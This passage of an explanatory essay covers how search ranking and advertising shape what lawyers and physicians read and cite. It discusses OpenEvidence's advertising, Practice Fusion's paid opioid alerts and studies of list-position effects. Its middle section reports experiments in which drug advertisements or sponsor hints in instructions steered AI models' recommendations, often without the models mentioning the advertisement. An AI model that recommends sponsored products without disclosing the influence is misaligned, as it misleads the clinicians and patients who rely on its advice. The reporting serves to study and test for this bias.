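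Fastcase was more open than its rivals. It introduced a feature that let users see the factors in its ranking and change their weights, so a lawyer could use one ranking to look for the leading case and another to look for recent examples.

### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

The law protects a trade secret only while its owner keeps it secret, so a vendor that published its ranking weights would lose that protection and let rivals copy years of tuning. Vendors have some reason to worry about their rivals. OpenEvidence and Doximity, which both sell AI tools for physicians, fought in court over allegations that included stolen trade secrets. They settled in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

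Publishing a ranking formula could also harm users, because people who know the formula can tailor their writing to rank higher. The danger is small in case law, since judges gain little when their opinions rank high in search results. It is larger in medicine, where authors, journals and drug companies all benefit when physicians find their articles.

Disclosure might not explain much anyway. Slaw's *The Case for Algorithmic Skepticism in Law*, a column by a speaker at a law librarians' conference, notes that even experts often don't understand how systems that learn from data work, and suggests testing such systems against fresh data. The columnist worries less about search than about software that recommends decisions, because a searcher can review the results and discard the bad ones. That distinction is fair, but a searcher can't review cases ranked below the point where she stopped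 reading.

Mart's request is modest enough to avoid most of these drawbacks. She wants vendors to explain in general terms what their software favours, how it classifies documents, which connections it draws between them and what it filters out, without having to publish code. Lawyers would then know when to try another search or database, which she connects with their duty to do competent research, and librarians would know what they were buying. Asking is sometimes enough, as when LexisNexis explained its filtering to her after she raised the subject with a representative.

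The case for disclosure is strongest for quirks like the one in Westlaw's court filter, which lawyers need to know about and competitors would learn little from. Publishing exact weights is harder to justify, since the weights change often and few lawyers could use them. Outsiders could compare the tools without either disclosure, provided that vendors let them run searches in bulk and publish the results.

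### Mistaken proxies and interested ones

Nothing in Mart's results suggests that a vendor favoured any case for gain. She uses "bias" to mean any preference built into a system, which every ranking must have.

A proxy for relevance is mistaken when the builders want what the user wants but measure it badly. PubMed's engineers, for example, used clicks because they had nothing better at that scale, and they listed the weaknesses themselves. A proxy is interested when someone gains from the tool favouring a particular item and that gain affects the rule. Builders have a reason to fix a mistaken proxy because it makes their product worse, but they have a reason to keep and conceal an interested one because it brings in money.

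The results page may not show whether the ranking rule serves someone's interests. A physician who finds an old trial ranked above the review that overturned it can't tell whether clicks or a payment put it there. One sign of a rule that serves someone's interests is that it keeps favouring the same party, but detecting this pattern takes many searches.

Some cases are hard to classify. Legal publishers sell commentary as well as court decisions, and some promote articles beside the search results. Mart cites the legal scholar Nicholas Stump's complaint that researchers cannot know how the publisher picked the articles. The publisher may have chosen the most useful ones, or the ones it sells.

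### Practice Fusion's paid alerts

A well-documented example of a paid-for rule in professional software involved alerts rather than a ranked list. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made electronic health records software with clinical decision support alerts, which prompted physicians about a patient's care. In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. The US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes the case.

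Practice Fusion admitted to soliciting and receiving kickbacks from an opioid company. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and had pitched the deal to the company as a good return on investment. The opioid company's marketing department funded the payment and helped design the alert.

The civil settlement covered thirteen other arrangements with drug companies, and the claims about them remain allegations. The government alleged that Practice Fusion let sponsors choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria that triggered it and in some cases draft its wording. According to the Department of Justice, the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards.

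The case shows that a vendor of professional software sold a drug company influence over what physicians saw on their screens. It is not evidence that anyone has sold places in professional search results, because an alert works differently from a ranked list. An alert appears without being requested and carries one message, whereas a physician who doubts the first item on a list can read the second. The size of the alerts' effect is also unknown. Physicians wrote many prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but the government did not estimate how many they would have written anyway.

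To prevent a repeat, prosecutors required Practice Fusion both to publish documents about its conduct and to hire an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before use.

### Clinical answer tools and advertising

OpenEvidence is an AI research assistant that gives clinicians written answers to their questions, with citations to the medical literature. The French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that a study in the medical journal *JAMA* counted 271 million questions from more than 950,000 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. A third of the questions were about treatment, the subject that interests drug companies most. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the journal's publisher licenses content to it.

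Clinicians use OpenEvidence for free. eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation* puts its 2025 revenue at $100 million, which comes from drug and device companies that pay for short video advertisements matched to doctors' searches. Sacra's *OpenEvidence vs Doximity* estimates that advertisers pay $70 to $150 or more per thousand views to reach physicians at the "highest-intent moment in their workflow". One of the company's investors told MedCity News (2026) that more questions create more advertising space to sell. The company therefore has a reason to be accurate, since physicians will not return to a tool that misleads them, and also a reason to keep its advertisers happy.

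OpenEvidence promises an "impenetrable separation" between its answers and its advertisements. It says that the systems that produce them are "fully unconnected", that it vets advertisers closely, and that it marks advertisements clearly. In its advertising policy, dated August 2024, the company commits to a distinct separation but reserves the right to change the policy at any time at its sole discretion.

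If the advertisements follow what doctors search for, the advertising system must receive some information about the question. This doesn't necessarily break the promise that advertisers won't influence answers, because the system can use that information to choose advertisements without changing the answer. But a physician can't verify from the screen that advertisers have no influence.

Even if advertising and answers were perfectly separated, a physician would still read an answer about a disease beside an advertisement for a drug that treats it. EBSCO objects to advertising in clinical tools alongside material that earns physicians continuing education credit, a practice it thought medicine had given up years ago. EBSCO sells a competing product and so has a commercial reason to complain, but its objection has merit because matching advertisements to questions puts promotion next to what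 the physician is trying to learn.

Drug companies can also influence the answers by publishing more trials and reviews, which gives the tool more favourable material to cite. Separating advertisements from answers does not prevent this. Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* describes a keynote by an OpenEvidence adviser at a meeting of professionals who work on medical publications, many of them for drug companies.

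Independent evidence on these tools concerns accuracy. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) describes tests that reached opposite conclusions. Researchers at NYU Langone Health found that OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate's Expert AI, did worse than general AI models on three sets of clinical questions. In another study, physicians rated OpenEvidence above three general models on questions the company supplied. None of the tests Palmer describes looked for an effect of advertising, so the separation rests on the company's word. The NYU team had to enter every question by hand because the company offered no automated access. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, said the company would grant such access case by case.

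Advertising that reaches an AI model can change which drugs it recommends. In an experiment at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, researchers gave 12 general AI models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians, with or without a real, labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the advertisement and 35% without it (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*). They often shifted from one appropriate treatment to another, and the advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs, so a physician checking an answer against guidelines would often find nothing wrong. In a subset of written answers, the models mentioned the advertisement only 29.9% of the time.

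The effect varied by developer. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026) reports an effect of more than 20 percentage points in Google's three models, 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's, and no clear effect in Anthropic's three most advanced models in the test. The researchers tested models from February 2026 and put the advertisement in the question itself, which OpenEvidence says it does not do. The experiment shows why the separation matters, but not whether any clinical tool has breached it.

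Users may be able to partly protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table before a recommendation. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) studied models whose operators' instructions hinted at a sponsor for one of several flights. Ten openly available models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for the table. Choosing a treatment is more complicated than choosing a flight, though, and a physician would have to suspect a sponsor before she thought of asking.

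The Mount Sinai researchers recommend that developers and health systems test AI tools with and without promotional content. An outside team could run this test on OpenEvidence only if the company let it switch the advertisements on and off. The results would matter to hospitals as well as physicians, because OpenEvidence has begun to sign contracts with hospitals. Payments from hospitals would make OpenEvidence less dependent on advertisers, though hospitals may have preferences of their own, such as cheaper drugs.

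## How an item's position changes what experts read and cite

A vendor's ranking rule matters only if experts act on the order it produces, and they appear to. Haque and Ginsparg (2009), who studied how physicists read lists of new papers, cite an analysis of search logs in which the chance of a click fell with rank r as r^−1.63. By that formula, the second result gets about a third as many clicks as the first, and the tenth about a fortieth.

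This pattern does not prove a position effect, because a good ranking puts the most useful documents first anyway.

### The examination model

The examination model separates the effect of an item's position from the item's own appeal by splitting a click into two steps. The user has to look at a position on the list, and the item there has to appeal to her:

chance of a click = chance that she looks at the position × chance that the item appeals to her once she looks

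The physician's list puts the older trial first and the systematic review that disproves it fifth. Suppose 80% of users look at the first result and 20% look at the fifth. Suppose also that 25% of those who see the trial open it, and 50% of those who see the review open it. The table shows the share of all users who would click each article in this order and with the two swapped.

| Article | Trial first, review fifth | Review first, trial fifth |
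|---|---|---|
| Older trial | 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% | 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% |
| Systematic review | 0.20 × 0.50 = 10% | 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% |

In the first order, the trial gets twice as many clicks as the review, although the review appeals to twice as many of the people who see it. Someone with only that column could not tell, because the same 20% and 10% would appear if users looked equally at both positions and preferred the trial. Swapping the two papers shows that position affects clicks, because the same trial gets four times as many clicks in first place as in fifth.

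Once engineers have estimated how often users look at each position, they can divide each article's click rate by that figure to recover its appeal (20% / 0.80 = 25% and 10% / 0.20 = 50%). Best Match was trained without this correction.

The model makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the chance of looking at a result depends only on its position, but a physician who finds her answer in the first result may never reach the fifth. The second is that a result's appeal doesn't depend on its position, but a user who trusts the tool may take a high rank as a recommendation. Laboratory evidence supports the idea that both position and appeal matter. In the eye-tracking studies reviewed in *You are how (and where) you search?*, web searchers gave top results far more attention and clicks than lower ones, and the perceived relevance of a result also affected their choices. These studies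 had between 18 and 36 participants each, mostly students, so they are weak evidence of how lawyers or physicians search at work.

To cite a document she has clicked on, a reader must read enough of it to judge it and decide that her argument needs it. She may also find it by another route, such as a colleague or another paper's reference list. An item's position could therefore affect clicks but have little or no effect on citations. Testing this requires lists whose order is unrelated to quality, and economists and physicists receive such lists by email.

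### The NBER's Monday email

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, circulates economics working papers before journals publish them. Every Monday it emails more than 23,000 subscribers a list of the week's papers, about 20 on average. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2015), in *It's Good to be First*, measured how a paper's place on that list affected its later readership and citations.

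The list is ordered by the papers' serial numbers. A paper gets its number when a staff member finishes a set of checks, such as whether every author has disclosed sources of funding. Authors cannot predict how long the checks will take, and the employee who compiles the list told the researchers that no author had ever asked her about the order. Because this process is not truly random, the team checked the order for patterns. Papers by highly cited authors were no more likely to come first than others. Papers that had waited longer for their checks did tend to come earlier, but the length of the wait did not predict citations.

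The team then compared papers within the same week, adjusting for the number of authors, their publication record, the field and the day of submission. The first paper on the list received 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. The view and download figures cover 2,110 papers announced in 2013 and 2014, and the citation figure covers 2,018 papers announced in 2012 and 2013.

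The estimated 27% gain in citations is the most important result here and the least precise. Its standard error is 13 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a gain of anywhere from about 1% to about 52%. For a paper with the average 14 citations, a 27% gain means roughly four more. Having a co-author with an earlier paper among the most cited 5% was associated with 51% more citations. The estimated gain from being listed first on one email was about half that, which is large for a position determined by an accident of paperwork.

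Below first place, a paper's position affected how much it was read but had no clear effect on how often it was cited. Each step down the list reduced a paper's views by about 1% and its downloads by 0.9%, but did not reduce its citations. Second place brought no clear gain on any measure. The last paper got a boost of 10% in views and 17% in downloads, but its gain in citations was too small to distinguish from chance. Perhaps the readers a paper loses by being listed twelfth are mostly browsing, and economists who work on its subject find it anyway. But if so, we would expect first place to bring few extra citations too. The estimate of a 27% gain in citations for first place is imprecise, and the true effect may well be smaller.

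Feenberg and colleagues also tested the most obvious objection, that better papers came first. The first paper's advantage in views grew when they compared it only with papers submitted on the same day, and stayed about the same when they compared it only with the second paper. They also adjusted for a paper's general appeal, measured by visits from people who hadn't come through the email, and the first paper still had about 27% more views. These checks are convincing for reading but less helpful for citations, because the citation estimates lost statistical significance in the smaller samples used for the first two checks, and the data on other visits began too late for the third.

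Expertise did little to reduce the effect of list position. Among readers with university addresses, the first paper's advantage was 26% in views and 23% in downloads, only slightly below the figures for all readers. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, the journal version of the study, suggest that readers short of time skim the list and concentrate on the first few papers. The study may understate the effect, because about half of the subscribers receive only the topics they have chosen, so a paper that was fifth on the full list could have been first on theirs.

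### Physicists who aim for the top

arXiv is a repository where physicists, and by now many other scientists, post papers before or alongside journal publication. On each weekday it announces the new papers in each subject, roughly in the order in which they arrived. The announcements that Haque and Ginsparg studied gave every abstract in full, so only the first two entries fitted on a screen. The order mattered for one day, and neither the archive nor its search results kept any trace of it afterwards.

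Haque and Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, had access to its logs. They counted the citations that 23,165 astrophysics papers announced between 2002 and 2004 had received by August 2008. Papers listed first had a median citation count 83% higher than papers further down.

Unlike NBER authors, arXiv authors can choose their paper's place in the listing by timing their submission. Papers that arrive just after the daily deadline, 16:00 US Eastern time, appear at the top of the next day's list. In astrophysics, five times as many papers arrived in the ten minutes after the deadline as in any ten-minute period outside the first half hour after it. Authors seem to have hurried to submit their better work, since papers from those ten minutes had a median of 20 citations, against 9 for papers that arrived more than half an hour after the deadline.

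To separate this self-promotion from the effect of being seen, Haque and Ginsparg looked at papers that had reached the top without any rush, usually because few authors had aimed for it that day. These accidental leaders still did better than papers lower down, in astrophysics and in two branches of theoretical particle physics:

| Subject | First place, all papers | First place by accident |
|---|---|---|
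| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% |
| High energy physics, theory | +50% | +38% |
| High energy physics, phenomenology | +100% | +71% |

The figures are gains in median citations. Early downloads showed the same pattern, with gains of 58% to 82% for all first-placed papers and 44% to 53% for those placed first by accident.

Feenberg and colleagues regard the arXiv results as open to manipulation because authors time their submissions. Looking only at papers that led the list by accident addresses much of this objection, but the timing of those papers was not random. They still arrived in the hours after the deadline, when it is afternoon in North America and the middle of the night in East Asia, and North American papers collect more citations in general. Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, therefore compared papers from the same region. In phenomenology, North American papers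 that came first by accident had a median of 14 citations, against 8 for those in the middle of the list. Among theory papers, the medians were 12 and 11. Haque and Ginsparg conclude that geography does not explain the pattern. That seems right for phenomenology, but in theory little of the gap remained once the comparison was limited to North American papers.

The later paper also found that articles near the end of the particle physics lists had more early readers, and more citations years later, than those in the middle. Some physicists used a page that showed the list in reverse. The authors suggest that others may lose concentration in the middle and recover it as they near the end.

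Haque and Ginsparg suggest that a position held for one day can still matter years later because extra readers in the first days lead to a few early citations, which bring more readers, who cite the paper in turn. They imagine a set of papers so similar in subject and quality that any of them would serve, and everybody cites the same one by convention. They offer this as a conjecture, but it fits the case where position should have the strongest effect, when several sources can serve the same purpose.

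### A sorted list and a shuffled one

Of the three lists, New Economics Papers is the closest to relevance ranking because, unlike the NBER's and arXiv's, it is meant to put the best papers first. It is an email service run by RePEc, a large online database of economics research, and it sends out lists of new papers in dozens of subfields. An algorithm sorts the papers by estimated value, using their titles and abstracts along with data on past papers. A volunteer editor then picks the ones that belong in the subfield and often improves the order.

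*Being in the Right Place* (Novarese and Wilson, 2013) measured how much of the top paper's advantage came from the sorting. Novarese, who directs the service, and Wilson left about two thirds of 577 lists, from 29 subfields, in the usual order and randomly shuffled the rest without telling subscribers. The top paper received 44% more downloads in the usual order than it would have if position made no difference, and 28% more in the shuffled lists. The sorting did put more attractive papers on top, but almost two thirds of the advantage remained when the order was random.

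In *Being in the Right Place* (2018), a revised version of the study, Harris, Novarese and Wilson used records of individual readers and left out lists of fewer than four papers. The advantage was then 57% in the usual order and 42% after shuffling.

Trust in the sorting does not seem to explain the whole effect. Subscribers may have learned to trust the order and kept trusting it after the shuffle. In that case the effect would come from a reasonable belief about quality, which a better ranking would justify. But if trust were the only cause, downloads should fall steadily from top to bottom, and the last paper received about a quarter more downloads than the one just above it. The download time stamps also suggest that trust was not the only cause. Readers who took several papers from one list worked straight down it in about two thirds of cases, but in 27% to 30% of cases they moved both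 up and down, as people do when they return to entries that caught their eye.

The top paper's advantage also depended on the length of the list. In short lists it disappeared once the researchers shuffled the order, which suggests that readers of a short list look at everything. In longer lists the top paper got a larger share of attention, and in the NBER data its advantage in downloads was larger in weeks with more than 20 papers.

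The RePEc experiment has a stronger design than the NBER study because the researchers randomised the order themselves. But the average entry received only about five downloads, compared with 195 for an NBER paper, and the experiment did not track citations. The table compares the three studies.

| List | What determined the order | Downloads for first place | Citations for first place |
|---|---|---|---|
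| NBER email | Paperwork, close to random | about +30% | +27% |
| arXiv astrophysics, all papers | Time of submission, which authors could choose | +82% | +83% |
| arXiv astrophysics, first by accident | Time of submission | +53% | +44% |
| RePEc lists, usual order | Algorithm and editors | +44% | Not measured |
| RePEc lists, shuffled | Random number generator | +28% | Not measured |

The arXiv figures compare medians and the others compare averages, so comparisons between studies are less meaningful than comparisons within one. In both the arXiv and the RePEc data, the advantage shrank when the researchers removed the effect of better papers coming first, but about half or more of it remained.

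### From announcements to searches

PubMed's logs suggest that position also affects what its searchers click. Over 80% of clicks fell on the first page even when results were sorted by date, so the quality of the match can't explain the pattern.

The 80% could have two other explanations. Many users may have wanted the newest articles, which date order lists first. And a search that finds 20 articles or fewer has no second page, so short lists account for some of the 80%. The date-order searches in the live test of Best Match are ambiguous in the same way. Among those with any click on the first page, more than 60% had a click on one of the top three articles, but some of those users will have typed a title and found their article at once. Kiester and Turp add that people who search on a phone are less likely to go through several pages, and that many users type short, broad queries that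 return more results than anyone will look through.

Position could have a weaker or stronger effect in a search tool than in an email. Haque and Ginsparg thought the effect might be much stronger in announcements, because a search engine fits ten results on a page while arXiv's format fitted two. A searcher can also rephrase her query and get a new list, which a subscriber to a weekly email can't do.

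Position probably affects citations more in search results than in a Monday email of papers, mainly because search results compete with each other. The papers in the email cover taxes, schools, exchange rates and hospitals, so citing the first doesn't give an economist less reason to cite the tenth. Search results all answer the same query. If ten decisions state the same rule and a lawyer needs one authority for it, she can stop at the first suitable one. In law, this competition seems to outweigh the reasons to expect a weaker effect, at least where the rule is settled. A lawyer who needs a particular precedent is more likely to keep looking until she finds it.

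### Prominence outside lists

A document's prominence is how easily people come across it by any route, so it depends on press coverage as well as the document's place on a list. Medical researchers cite studies more often after a major newspaper reports on them. Newspapers may simply pick the important studies, but evidence from a strike suggests that coverage itself increases citations. Haque and Ginsparg recount that the paper's journalists kept preparing stories during the strike, but these never reached readers. The studies in those stories did not gain the extra citations that studies covered in normal times did.

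Easier access to a document does not always have this effect. Haque and Ginsparg also cite a trial in eleven scientific journals, in which researchers made randomly chosen articles free to read. Those articles were downloaded more but were no more likely to have been cited a year later. A year is short, but the result is a reason not to treat downloads as a measure of influence. Free access mainly helps people who have already found an article, whereas a newspaper story or a place at the top of a list helps people discover it.

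### The Irish Wikipedia trial

The most direct test of how prominence affects a profession comes from Irish law. In *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024) chose Ireland because Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases, so they could pick important cases. Irish judges rely on precedent much as English and American judges do, and Supreme Court decisions bind every lower court.

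The researchers sorted 154 Supreme Court decisions into 77 pairs. The two decisions in each pair came from the same area of law and the same year, and judges and the press had cited them about equally often. Law students, supervised by their teachers, wrote a Wikipedia-style article on every decision. The researchers then published one randomly chosen article from each pair and held back the other. They put 7 articles online in April 2019, 4 in October 2019 and 66 in May 2020, and counted citations by Irish judges until the end of 2020.

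Decisions with a published article gained about 0.12 citations a month relative to the others, equal to 23% of the pre-trial average of 0.52. If the articles had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in 7 or 8 of every 100 random assignments (p = 0.074), so the overall result is suggestive but misses the usual 5% threshold.

The effect appeared mainly in the High Court, which hears serious cases for the first time. Citations there rose by 0.129 a month from a base of 0.193, or about 66% (p < 0.001). In the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court the effect was close to zero, and the difference between the courts was statistically significant. The result held when any one pair of decisions was left out, and after adjusting for the pandemic, which had reduced the number of judgments. Because most of the articles went online in May 2020, the trial mainly measures their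 first seven or eight months.

Thompson and colleagues think time pressure explains the difference between the courts. The High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, and the appeal courts had one for every 26. This explanation is plausible, but the trial randomised articles, not workloads, and the courts differ in other ways. For instance, by the time a case reaches appeal, a judge and two sets of lawyers have already worked out which precedents matter.

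### Did the judges borrow the wording?

Wikipedia could change which case a judge cites even if the judge then relies only on the official text of the decision. To see whether the articles' content also influenced the judgments, the researchers compared the wording of the articles and the judgments. They measured how closely the word counts matched, giving rare words more weight. They used the unpublished articles as a baseline, since a judgment about a case will share some vocabulary with any summary of it.

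After publication, judgments resembled the published articles more than the unpublished ones. The difference remained when the team removed direct quotations from the articles, so shared quotations from the original decision do not fully explain it. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the articles influenced the language of the judgments, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on High Court citations. The p-values ranged from 0.035 to 0.137 across versions of the analysis, and the similarity score does not show how much text judges borrowed.

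It is also unclear who did the reading. Several routes could lead from a Wikipedia article to a judgment:

- The judge or an assistant may have looked up the case.
- A lawyer may have used the article in a written submission, which the judge then followed.
- A journalist may have drawn on it for a story that the judge or the lawyers read.

The team's best evidence for the first route is that citations supporting the judge's conclusion rose by 85%, while citations to cases the judge set aside as not applicable hardly changed. If lawyers on both sides had used Wikipedia and judges had simply responded to their arguments, both types would probably have risen. However, the difference between the two had a p-value of 0.083, and citations of the second type were so rare (fewer than one per decision before the trial, on average) that a rise would be hard to detect. Judges may also borrow more from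 the winning side's submissions, which could produce the same pattern. The lawyers' submissions would help settle the question, but the researchers could not readily get them.

Most of the extra High Court citations, about 0.108 of the 0.129 a month, were neutral, meaning that the judge described the general state of the law. This limits what the trial can show about the outcomes judges reached.

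Part of the effect may have come from search ranking. When someone searches the web for a court decision, the search engine often puts the Wikipedia article about it near the top and shows an extract in a panel beside the results. An assistant who typed in the name of a case would have seen the students' summary without looking for it.

Before the Irish trial, Thompson and a colleague, Hanley, ran a randomised trial with Wikipedia articles on chemistry. They reported in 2018 that the articles influenced what scientists published. The Irish trial's comparison of wording adapts their method.

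### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies changes the order of results in a legal or medical database and then tracks whether the documents are cited in briefs, judgments or articles. The NBER, arXiv and RePEc studies vary the order of announcements rather than search results. The Wikipedia trials vary prominence without changing the professional databases. The live test of Best Match did vary the ranking in a professional tool, but it measured clicks.

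A vendor could run the missing experiment at little risk to its users by randomly swapping neighbouring results, such as the third and fourth, in a small share of searches. It would later check whether the higher-placed one appeared more often in users' work. Counting clicks would be easy, but linking a search to the resulting brief or article would be harder. The vendor would need to know who had searched and what they then wrote, and a law firm has good reason to keep both confidential.

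PubMed's change of default from date order to Best Match allows a rougher test without such records. If position affects citation, articles that Best Match moved up should have gained citations after the switch relative to similar articles that it moved down. The timing makes the result hard to interpret, because the new site replaced the old one in May 2020, when the pandemic was also changing what medical researchers read and cited.

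## Whether search tools narrow what a profession cites

A position effect moves citations from one work to another, but the profession may still cite as widely as before. The first paper listed in the NBER's Monday email gained about 27% more citations, but each week's email put a different paper first. A search tool, by contrast, can rank the same few works at the top for years. If most experts who search a subject see those works first, the works may take a growing share of the field's citations.

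Concentration is the degree to which a field's citations go to a few works. Researchers measure it in several ways, and they disagree about the effect of search tools partly because they use different measures.

### How to measure concentration

Suppose a field has ten papers with 100 citations between them, split 40, 20, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 0, 0 and 0.

- The share of papers with at least one citation is 70%. A lower share means more concentration.
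- The share of papers that takes most of the citations, with "most" often set at 80%, is 40%, because the top four papers have 80 citations. Here too, a lower share means more concentration.
- The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two papers picked at random (possibly the same one twice), divided by twice the average number of citations. It is 0 if all papers have equal counts and comes close to 1 if one paper in a large field has them all. Here the average gap is 11.4 and the average count is 10, so the coefficient is 0.57.
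- The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to see whether a few firms dominate a market, adds up the squares of the papers' shares. Here it is 0.40² + 0.20² + 3 × 0.10² + 2 × 0.05² = 0.235.

If the field doubles and the ten new papers have the same citation counts as the original ten, the first three measures stay the same. The Herfindahl index halves to about 0.12, although citations are no more evenly spread than before. The index is also unaffected by uncited papers, even if the field published another thousand of them.

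A high concentration of citations can be good or bad. If every physician stopped citing an older trial and instead cited the review that disproved it, concentration might rise and patients would be better off.

### A head start of one reader

PubMed ranks results partly by how often people have viewed them, Google Scholar partly by how often authors have cited them, and Westlaw partly by what earlier customers did. Ranking by past use can turn a document's small early lead into a large one.

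Suppose two equally good papers, A and B, cover the same subject. By chance, 11 people have opened A and 10 have opened B, so the tool lists A first. Each month 100 people search the subject. Of these, 90 look at the first result and 30 look at the second, and half of those who look at a paper open it. A therefore gains 45 readers a month and B gains 15.

| Time | Readers of A | Readers of B | A's share |
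|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| After 1 month | 56 | 25 | 69% |
| After 6 months | 281 | 100 | 74% |
| After 12 months | 551 | 190 | 74% |

A's share levels off at 75% because the second position still attracts some readers. It could go higher if people also treat high view or citation counts as a sign of quality.

The loop would keep A ahead even if B were much better. If everyone who looked at B opened it, B would gain 30 readers a month and still fall further behind. An engineer could break the loop by using the examination model to correct for position, which would show that A and B are equally appealing.

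### Why varied queries weaken the loop

The example assumes that everyone runs the same search. Suppose instead that only 20 of the 100 monthly searches return both papers, while 40 return A without B and 40 return B without A. Each paper comes first on the lists that leave out the other. A now gains 27 readers a month and B gains 21, so A's advantage, which was three to one, shrinks to less than four to three. A better paper can also overtake one that ranks above it. If 70% of those who look at B open it, B gains about 29 readers a month and soon takes first place on the shared lists too.

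*The egalitarian effect of search engines* (Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, 2006) found this mechanism at work on the web. The paper first models a world without search, in which people follow links from page to page and a page's traffic is proportional to the number of links pointing to it. It then models a world in which everyone uses a search engine that ranks pages by their links. In a log of 7 million queries to AltaVista, a search engine of the time, clicks fell with rank r as r^−1.63, the same exponent that Haque and Ginsparg cite. Combined with the relation between links and rank, this implied that traffic should grow as the number of links raised to the power 1.8. A page with ten times as many links would get about 60 times the traffic, so search would make popular pages far more dominant.

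Fortunato and colleagues' model predicted that a site's traffic would grow faster than its number of links. Across 28,164 websites, traffic grew more slowly, so a site with ten times the links had less than ten times the traffic. They traced the error to the model's assumption that every query ranks the whole web. A real query returns only the pages that match it, so an obscure page on an unusual subject can come near the top of a short list. Under the click rule, the first page in a list of ten gets about 43 times as many clicks as the last, compared with about 6 billion times as many in a list of a million. When the team simulated 4.5 million queries with a realistic mix of long and short lists, the model reproduced the traffic data.

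The simulation's result carries over to professional search only in part. The simulation gave every page an equal chance of matching a query, regardless of popularity, but a famous review article may match more queries than a narrow study does. The argument also depends heavily on short lists of results, and many PubMed users type broad queries that return thousands of articles. A lawyer who searches for a rule together with the unusual facts of her case is better protected from the loop than a student who types "negligence".

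### Fewer and newer citations

The best-known evidence that online research narrows citation comes from Evans (2008), *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*. Evans combined a database of 34 million articles and their citations with records of when each journal's issues went online. He compared each journal or subfield with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between fields such as ornithology and law. He also adjusted for the general rise in citations over the years and for the length of articles and their reference lists.

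As more back issues went online, authors cited newer work, fewer different articles and fewer journals. The articles in the database cited work that was 5.6 years old on average. The model predicted that this average would fall below 4.5 years if 15 more years of a journal's issues became available both by subscription and free. A typical journal had about 600 different articles cited in a year, and the model predicted that this number would fall to 200 if five more years of issues went online by both routes. One more year of free issues was associated with 14% fewer different articles cited. Ten more years of issues behind a subscription raised the Herfindahl index of citations within a journal, a measure of concentration, from 0.088 to 0.105. Free access slightly lowered the index, so the finding on concentration is less uniform than the finding on the number of articles.

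Evans suggested that a scholar who leafs through printed volumes comes across work she was not looking for, some of it old. Online, she goes straight to what matches her query and follows links to what others have cited, so she reaches the prevailing view sooner and is more likely to adopt it. *Electronic Research Publications* (2008), the university's press release, adds that search tools often measure relevance by how often earlier users selected an item, which creates a feedback loop.

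Phil Davis, a former science librarian, took this further on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2008). He argued that the narrowing is caused by the tools that come with online access, such as relevance ranking and citation counts, rather than by access itself. He also doubted that the narrowing was a problem, since science is supposed to move from discovery to consensus. His explanation is plausible, but Evans observed when journals went online, not how people searched them. According to the press release, the narrowing was strongest in the life sciences, but Evans's data end in 2005 and PubMed had no relevance sort until 2013, so PubMed's relevance ranking did not cause the narrowing he found there.

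Stevan Harnad, a campaigner for free access to research, accepted the finding but explained it more favourably. In *Are Online and Free Online Access Broadening or Narrowing Research*, he argues that researchers used to cite whatever their library could afford, and that with everything within reach they can cite only the best work. He notes that in astrophysics, where nearly all papers are free online, reference lists had become slightly shorter. Harnad's account and Evans's predict the same citation counts, so the counts cannot show which is right. Deciding between them would require judging, without relying on citations, whether the articles that lost citations were worse.

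### A century of wider citation

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008) soon reported the opposite trend in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*. They followed more than 27 million papers and counted the citations each received in its first two and first five years.

By every measure they used, citations had become more dispersed in medicine, in the natural sciences and engineering, and in the social sciences. In the early 1970s about half of all papers received a citation within two years. Among papers published in 2005, the figure was 80% in medicine, 60% in the natural sciences and engineering, and 55% in the social sciences. The share of papers needed to account for 80% of the citations also rose:

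| Field | Papers from 1990 | Papers from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 24% | 33% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 23% | 28% |
| Social sciences | 19% | 28% |

Citations in the humanities showed no trend and remained extremely concentrated, with 7.2% of articles receiving 80% of them. Scholars in those fields often cite books, which this count leaves out.

The timing is also evidence against the simple view that computers narrowed citation. In medicine and the natural sciences, citations grew more concentrated from the 1960s until about 1990, when most researchers still read journals on paper. They then became less concentrated while journals were going online. Larivière and colleagues suggest that changes in the number of papers published about 15 years earlier may explain such swings.

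Their Herfindahl index also fell, but this adds little because, as they acknowledge, the fall reflects growth in the number of papers. The index halved for the same reason in the example of the field that doubled in size. The argument depends on the other two measures, since they count uncited papers and do not fall merely because a field grows.

### How both findings can hold

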